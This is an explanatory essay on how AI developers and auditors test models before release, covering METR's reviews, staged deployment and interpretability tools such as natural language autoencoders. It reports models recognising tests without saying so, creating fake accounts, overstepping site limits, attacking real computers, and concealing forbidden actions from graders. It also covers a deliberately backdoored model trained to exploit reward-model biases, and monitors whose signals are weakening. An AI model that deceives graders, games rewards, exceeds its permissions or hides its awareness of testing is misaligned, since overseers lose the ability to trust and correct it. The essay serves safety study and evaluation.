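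Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while the AISI exercise produced nine in 43 runs. In most of the 481 million, the model presumably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone, so the low average is poor evidence of how a model would behave in the few situations where it could do serious harm.

A log of the forms Claude submitted on the websites would be enough to reveal the police tip, and blocking real submissions would have prevented it. Neither required understanding Claude's network. Understanding the network might have helped determine whether Claude took the website for real and sent the message anyway, which would affect how worried one should be about a more capable model in the same position.

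### Low risk because of limited ability

Eleven days later, METR gave its opinion of Anthropic's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

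Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the evidence for them. This opacity comes from the company, not the model, and Anthropic could remove it by disclosing more, at some commercial cost.

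The reason for METR's agreement matters more than the agreement itself. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that tries to cause harm, is able to, and meets no safeguard that stops it. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model would try and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. If its chance of being able to succeed is one in a thousand, the total risk is:

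0.10 × 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to succeed, and nothing else changes, the risk becomes:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 2.5%

This risk is 500 times higher, although the later model is no worse in character and its safeguards are no weaker. To bring the risk back down, its developer would need much better safeguards or much better evidence that the model would not try to cause harm. A test that the model can recognise as a test provides poor evidence of what it would try.

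Testers may not be able to rely for much longer on models being too limited to cause serious harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A month earlier, METR had also failed to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. If testers cannot show that a model is incapable of serious harm and cannot tell how it acts when it does not suspect a test, a good score does not establish whether it would cause serious harm after release.

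Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra is writing about what outside auditors can verify, but her point applies to safety cases in general. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests correctly without learning whether the tests measure the right thing.

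### The defence of behavioural testing

Tests are still useful. The AISI exercise used Mythos 5's behaviour to expose a serious fault that Anthropic's pre-release assessment had not made apparent. A defender of testing can therefore argue that the remedy for a recognisable test is a more realistic one, as it was with Volkswagen's engines. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unnatural responses from software tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that look for misbehaviour.

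OpenAI has also tried to predict directly how models will behave in use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports an exercise with about 1.3 million conversations. Predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But the method could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate could occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

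Realistic tests of dangerous behaviour can put outsiders at risk. UK AISI had given its agents live internet access because real attackers have it, and some agents used it against real systems. The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its work in the autumn with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Both decisions protect outsiders, but they may also make the tests easier for models to recognise, because a model could notice mistakes in an imitation of the internet.

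Staged release avoids this difficulty because people observe the model doing real work. A developer can start with its own staff, then add a small group of customers, and open the model to everyone only if nothing alarming happens. It can also withhold the riskiest abilities from the general public, as Anthropic does with Fable.

Monitoring can continue at every stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that checks models in testing for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a safeguard can work whatever the model believes about its situation, but it has to keep pace with the models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find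 that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Observation in use is best at finding faults that are frequent and do limited damage, such as unwanted forms. Suppose a company lets selected customers give a new model 300,000 real tasks, and its monitors, which miss nothing, find no serious misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious misbehaviour is probably below one in 100,000 tasks. But if only one task in 10,000 gives the model a chance to do something catastrophic, it has had only about 30 such chances, and the same rule gives an upper limit of 10% on how often it would take one. Waiting for more real tasks would lower that limit, but the company might discover the fault only when it causes a catastrophe.

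## Anthropic's attempt to read its models before release

If a model can tell when it is being tested, its developers may learn more from its activations than from its answers. Anthropic has examined the activations of several Claude models before releasing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in an April 2025 essay, which remains the leading statement of the claim that very powerful future models must be understood first.

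### Amodei's argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei worries most about deception. Training could unintentionally give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He compares looking for these traits in conversation to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

Amodei blames opacity for other problems too. Users can trick a model into revealing dangerous information, and its developers learn of each trick only when somebody finds it. Businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set limits on its errors. He also says the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment. That overstates the obstacle, because American lenders may use a complex model if they give applicants the real reasons for their decisions.

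He thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a tendency to lie, a desire for power or a weakness in the safeguards, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic also set itself the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

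If the MRI took the five to ten years he estimates, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after the systems he wants to examine. He proposes more research, and export controls on chips to keep democratic countries one or two years ahead of China. Those countries could then use part of their lead to work on interpretability, but even a two-year lead would be shorter than the minimum delay of three years.

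Amodei does not want governments to require such check-ups yet, because the methods are so immature that nobody knows what a law should require. He would instead have companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. Anthropic sells the models that would be tested, so a compulsory test could delay its products. Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. A company with a lot to gain from releasing a model therefore also decides how well it must understand that model first, though this does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

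Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in real-world use, because researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts. Mythos 5's fake accounts have since provided such evidence through the model's actions. Deception can therefore show up in behaviour, though perhaps only after it has affected someone.

### From features to sentences

When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to turn each of a model's activations into a long list of features, set nearly all of them to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest. Using so few features at a time tends to produce readable ones, such as "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, but these were probably a small fraction of the total, since Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion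 or more.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Anthropic reported that this method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

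In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences. It uses two further models, both of which start as copies of the one under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one token, in a layer past the middle of the network.
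2. They give this activation to the first copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The verbalizer does not see the text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it.
4. A program measures how far the result is from the original. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and makes the reconstructor better at using them.

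Before training, the copies wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage.

They score the result by comparing it with the crudest possible guess, which is the average activation:

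score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 4 and 2, and the average activation was 0 and 0. Guessing the average would give an error of 4² + 2² = 20. If the reconstructor produced 2 and 1, its error would be 2² + 1² = 5, and its score would be 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the researchers average the errors over many activations. Scores rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8 at the end, so the reconstructions still missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

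Anthropic introduced the method with an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model started the second line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as they intended, in one case to "a ferocious mouse".

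### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and only indirectly rewards true descriptions. The two copies might, for example, develop a hidden code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so a hidden code seems unlikely in these models.

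The verbalizer can also include a false sentence without penalty if the reconstructor ignores it. When the researchers deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing a true one usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for judging individual claims. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, its descriptions may include guesses about things the activation does not contain.

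In an experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, researchers replaced the summaries used in the first stage of training with entirely implausible statements. The finished autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the statements are true. The plausible tone of the Claude descriptions is also weak evidence of their truth, because the first stage of training taught the verbalizer to sound plausible.

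Some of the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Anyone can catch these errors by rereading the passage, but claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked that way. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, and they trust a claim more when it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also try to confirm important findings by another method.

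Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain what the model does, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses. In the rabbit experiment, changing the supposed plan changed what the model wrote, which is stronger evidence than the description alone.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model had come to represent the user as a non-native English speaker long before it wrote a foreign word. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the team found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

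In another case, the researchers told the model to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers do not think it had planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of features, also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

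The most important finding was that the model sometimes showed signs of recognizing an evaluation without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work by Anthropic staff, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

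Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It rose when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's sense of being tested, and fell when they altered them to weaken it. It was equal or lower on more realistic versions of eleven evaluations. But the method can miss obvious cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long answer. The measure is useful for comparing two tests, but not for determining how often a model believes it is being tested.

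### An auditor looking for a planted motive

To test whether the descriptions help an investigator, researchers need a model with a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others at Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave. Many developers train their models with a reward model, a program that scores answers. Haiku was first trained on fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

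An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause. It succeeded if it established that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases. Merely noticing chocolate in an omelette was not enough. The researchers varied the agent's tools:

| Training data the agent could search | With natural language autoencoders | With sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could find the root cause | No reliable help |
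| Only the first stage, including the fictional documents | No benefit, since searching already worked well | No reliable help |
| All of it | Succeeded more often | No reliable help |

The top row matters most because an outside auditor often has no access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found descriptions of this as an example of known reward-model biases. The descriptions helped the agent see what the odd behaviours had in common, but did not help it find many more of them.

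The researchers had some advantages that a real auditor would lack. The auditor knew there was something to find, and they read a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant information. Descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier scheme had undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

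The amount of text the method generates also limits its use. Describing a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of anything much longer. They can therefore use the method to investigate a suspicious episode, but not to monitor everything a model does.

### The global workspace

A less demanding approach followed in July. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe and control some of what happens in their brains, such as a plan to go shopping, but not the processes that adjust their posture. Some neuroscientists think that a "global workspace" makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's researchers report that language models have developed a similar division, with a small set of representations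 that a model can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

They find this set with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens picks out the concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize". It does this by estimating how changes in an activation affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Suppose that raising one number in a layer by 1 typically raises the score of the word "spider" by 3, and that raising another by 1 lowers the score by 1. If the two numbers are 2 and 1, the lens gives "spider" 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 points, even if the model never writes the word. Once the averages are known, each reading takes a single multiplication by a table of numbers.

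Averaging includes some contexts that contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that sorts activations into groups and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. If harmful plans need deliberate reasoning, an auditor could concentrate on the workspace and skip most of the network, although a harmful habit that works automatically might never appear in the workspace.

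### Near-term safety instead of full understanding

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of models at other levels of detail.

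Anthropic tries to read its models partly because it needs help with problems it already has. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each decision. Another reason is that models' written reasoning, which is easier to examine, is becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second program can check it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

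Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already seen that a model's written text can leave out a lot. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts in program code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but the model's own text did not. In a simpler experiment, Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated a reward for even ones. It chose 42 and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. That result was fragile, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

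The need to read activations is therefore growing just as the team moves away from trying to read them in full. This does not rule out the 2027 goal, since people can detect a problem without a full account of the network. The team traced the Russian answers to bad data, for example, without knowing every step. But anyone who claims to detect problems "reliably" needs some idea of how many the method misses, and researchers know that only for models in which somebody has planted the problem. In the language and calculator cases, staff noticed the odd behaviour first, and the descriptions then helped them explain it.

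METR was not confident in October that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic looks unlikely to meet its goal for a model that conceals its aims, the case Amodei cares about most, even if "by 2027" means the end of that year. Meanwhile, it has kept releasing more capable models. In practice, Anthropic uses interpretability as one source of evidence about a release, and has not delayed releases until it meets the goal.

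### Too complex to summarise?

Some critics think Anthropic was right to give up on full mechanisms and should have done so earlier. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather. Meteorologists and psychologists study larger patterns, rather than every molecule in the atmosphere or every neuron behind a decision, because a complex system has properties that its parts do not have on their own.

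Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind cannot fully describe an advanced model. Such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, while the model's weights fill terabytes, about a billion times more. If so short a text could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

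Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because they were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a simpler method, the linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

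Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, takes the opposite view in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Its head, Eric Ho, replies that biologists have made great progress with equally complex systems despite imperfect measurements. Researchers can record every number in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They have also found more order than the complexity objection implies. Language models, for example, represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation. Ho estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so a lack of results might be partly due to a lack of effort.

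The compression argument is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model. It is less convincing against a short answer to one question, such as whether a model's activations represent its situation as a test, because that answer can leave out nearly everything else in the network. Natural language autoencoders give such answers by looking for patterns in whole activations, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The point about unusual cases still applies, though, because an auditor who reads 50 tokens may miss the one that matters.

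The probe that outperformed sparse autoencoders also reads a model's activations, so its success is less of a setback for interpretability than it first appears. However, a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. These are available for harmful messages, but nobody has a collection of real plots by advanced models. In the auditing experiment, where nobody told the agent what the motive was, the natural language method helped and sparse autoencoders did not.

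### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made a more moderate criticism in May 2025. He argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception, because every method leaves part of a network unexplained, which is the gap Barez and colleagues warn about. A very capable model might also represent a deceptive plan in a form that researchers do not recognise. Nanda still sees a use for interpretability, because behavioural tests are also unreliable and interpretability, which fails for different reasons, can catch some of what those tests miss.

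Nanda's team changed direction a year before Anthropic's did. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and others announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI safe. They now measure progress by results on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet as an example to follow. Anthropic's researchers wanted to see how Claude would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested, and a simple adjustment to its activations worked better than more elaborate methods.

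This position fits the evidence from Opus 4.6 better than either Amodei's hope of an MRI or the view that the research has achieved almost nothing. Reading activations revealed suspicions that tests of behaviour had not, but it also produced false details and had at least one clear miss. A developer can reasonably treat a worrying description as a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

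### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a more hopeful claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had earlier helped persuade the field that neurons are tangled. In *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, van Rooyen (2026) reported on 6 November that the claim had drawn a lot of attention and that South African experts considered the findings unverified.

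Cammarata disputes the usual view that neurons respond to unrelated things because a network has too few of them for its concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. He and others had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in the model's last layer. He says ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, make 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, they could study ordinary models without training special ones with most of their connections removed.

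The supporting paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, four days after van Rooyen's report. It argues that neurons in a language model are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, and that people can describe each one briefly and predict when it will respond. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the sparsity test. At each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen parts of each layer and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

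This result comes from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. The number of neurons needed still grew, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A person trying to follow a single step would therefore have more to read in a more capable model.

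A small average rise in loss can also hide large changes in rare cases. The loss at one token is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose the average loss is 2 and rises by 2.9%, or 0.058. If the whole rise fell on one token in a hundred, the loss at those tokens would increase by 5.8, and the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of about 330 (e^5.8). The weak neurons that the researchers switched off might matter a great deal there. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related concern, that people wanted interpretability largely because models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the technique works on those companies' models.

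Experts disagree sharply. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) names Nanda among those who dispute the claim. Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's head, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

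Some of the disagreement is probably about the word "understand". Cammarata can be right that most neurons have one main job while Hilton is right that nobody can explain how billions of weights together produce an answer. Knowing each neuron's job might not reveal what the neurons do together, just as a list of every employee's job title would not reveal that three of them were planning a fraud. Researchers could test how useful the neuron descriptions are by hiding a motive in a model, giving the descriptions to an auditing agent and seeing whether the agent finds the motive.
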